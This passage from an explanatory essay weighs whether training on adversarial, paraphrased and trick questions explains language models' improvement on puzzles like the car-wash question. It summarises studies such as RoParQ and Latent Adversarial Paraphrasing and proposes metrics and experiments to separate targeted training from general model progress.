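Most of the improvement didn't depend on adversarial writing, though. When Wallace and colleagues used the same data to train ALBERT, ordinary statements about these ten paragraphs raised its score from 69.1% to 83.1%, and adversarial ones raised it to 85.8%, so ordinary statements were enough for about five sixths of the gain. On two outside tests, none of the three kinds of data made a noticeable difference. Many rounds can make adversarial data better than ordinary data, but the experiment shows this advantage only for new statements about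 familiar paragraphs.

### Training for consistent answers

More recent work trains models to give the same answer however someone words a question. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, had two language models reword multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and two other benchmarks, and kept the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered reliably in only one or two of three wordings. Choi then trained models to restate a question, reword it, and check that the answer stayed the same.

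Choi measures consistency by how much a model's accuracy varies between the three wordings. The published score is

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of question $i$. Undoing the logarithm gives the average variation in percentage points, which is easier to read. These are the results for general knowledge, with a larger untrained model from the same family for comparison:

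| Model | Variation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Larger model | Its variation | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 70B | 10.7 | 86.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7 → 73.5 | 24B | 11.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2 → 82.1 | 30B | 11.4 | 86.6 |

Llama improved most, but Choi had selected the questions because Llama was inconsistent on them. Almost any change to Llama's parameters would make it look more consistent on those questions, just as retraining RoBERTa made it look better on questions that one copy of it had got wrong. Fine-tuning Llama on the same questions without the rewording exercise would show how much of its gain is real. The gains for Mistral and Qwen are more reliable evidence, and they are much smaller.

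On mathematics questions, Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid the need for reworded questions altogether. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, changes the numbers that represent a request inside the model. They had noticed that the rewordings a model handles worst tend to lie far from the original in this internal representation, although the correlation was only 0.36. The method therefore looks for the largest internal change $\delta$ that barely affects how well the model predicts a good response:

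$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon$$

$J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the model's prediction errors without and with the change, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. The method then holds $\delta$ fixed, trains the model to respond well despite it, and repeats the process.

The test has 100 requests to an assistant, each with ten rewordings. Another language model compared the responses with GPT-4's. When only the worst response to each request counted, models trained with the method won against GPT-4 more often than models with ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. A gain of 4 points is four more wins, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. These requests are closer to everyday use than trick questions are, but the comparison measures the overall quality of responses and doesn't isolate everyday knowledge.

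### Training on hidden constraints

*ImpRIF* (2026) comes closer to the car-wash problem. It trains models on instructions with unstated constraints that take several steps to work out, and a program checks the reasoning. The trained models improved on several benchmarks of complex instructions and sometimes did better than larger models. But the constraints come mainly from a prepared collection of objective facts, so the results don't show whether a model would notice that a car has to be at the car wash.

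Research on puzzles gives mixed hints about how far such training might generalize. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), training on one type of visual puzzle improved a model on that type but not on the others, while training on a mixture improved it on all types. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports much wider transfer. After training on logic puzzles alone, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 36% of a set of hard mathematics problems within 32 attempts, up from 16%. However, puzzles have explicit rules, so these results may not extend to problems with unstated constraints.

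Training on trick questions could also teach a model to look for tricks everywhere. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models apply riddle-solving strategies to questions that merely look like riddles. For example, a model that has learned the riddle comparing a kilogram of steel with a kilogram of feathers may say that a kilogram of steel weighs the same as half a kilogram of feathers. *The Riddle Riddle* leaves open whether fine-tuning on such questions would reduce these errors, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

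### Fixing one famous question

A developer could also train a model on the car-wash question itself. The fix would work for the famous wording and might do nothing for similar questions. To detect this, one could compare an older and a newer model on the famous wording, with accuracies $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$, and on new questions that depend on the same kind of constraint, with accuracies $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$:

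$$\text{specific gain}=(F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}})-(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})$$

If accuracy rises from 0% to 100% on the famous question and from 5% to 35% on the new ones, 70 points of the gain are specific to the famous question. If accuracy on the new questions rises to 95% instead, only 10 points are. The new questions should include some where walking is right, as in the paired experiments.

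The existing tests weren't designed for this comparison, but they provide some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues tried six phrasings of the car-wash question on seven open-weight models, and six of the models preferred walking every time, so the original failure didn't depend on one wording.

Some later models also succeed on too many questions for a simple fix to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered all 16 presence questions in CORE-100 correctly. GPT-5.4 missed over half of them, but without its score on the famous wording, we can't tell whether it had learned that one answer separately.

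Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't seem to have simply memorised the answer, since it rarely recommended driving when Jo used a long prompt, and a firmly memorised answer should have appeared more often. Only two of the six responses that recommended driving mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other responses mentioned this but still didn't recommend driving.

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues still illustrated the problem with wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek to a 50-metre version of the question. The caption doesn't give model versions, so these answers may come from models released before the question became famous.

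### Better models or better-targeted data?

Targeted training may have mattered less than larger models, broader training data and extended reasoning. Bartolo and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison on the questions that beat BiDAF. With ordinary training data, BiDAF had an F1 score of 21.3 and RoBERTa 64.3, a difference of 43 points. Adding 10,000 adversarial questions to the training data raised BiDAF's score by 3 points and RoBERTa's by 5. The comparison favors RoBERTa because workers chose the questions to beat BiDAF, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

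The RoParQ results support the same conclusion. On general knowledge, each larger model was more accurate and more consistent than the smaller model in its family, even after the smaller one had been trained for consistency. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a better prompt fixed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on the car-wash question without further training.

Other evidence suggests that training can help. Retraining older systems on corrected word-sense labels raised their scores by 5 to 6 points without changing their design, and *ImpRIF* sometimes beat larger models. The case for extended reasoning is also weaker than that for better models in general, since it added only about 3 points in *BrainBench*.

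General progress, rather than training on trick questions, probably explains most of the improvement on them since 2019, but the higher scores alone can't prove it. New models differ from old ones in size, training data and reasoning all at once, and developers rarely disclose whether their training data included trick questions.

An experiment could separate these causes by comparing three copies of a small open-weight model with a larger model from the same family. One copy would train on trick questions, another would train on the same amount of ordinary text, and the third would get no new training but would reason at length before answering. People who hadn't seen the training questions would then write new ones about different situations, in pairs where a small edit reverses the answer. If the copy trained on trick questions did best on these, the targeted data would explain the improvement.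 If it did best only on situations from its training, the larger model or the longer reasoning would be the better remedy.

Measuring the effect of training on errors in everyday use would require a large random sample of real requests. If 1% of a model's answers contained an error of this kind and training halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 requests for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
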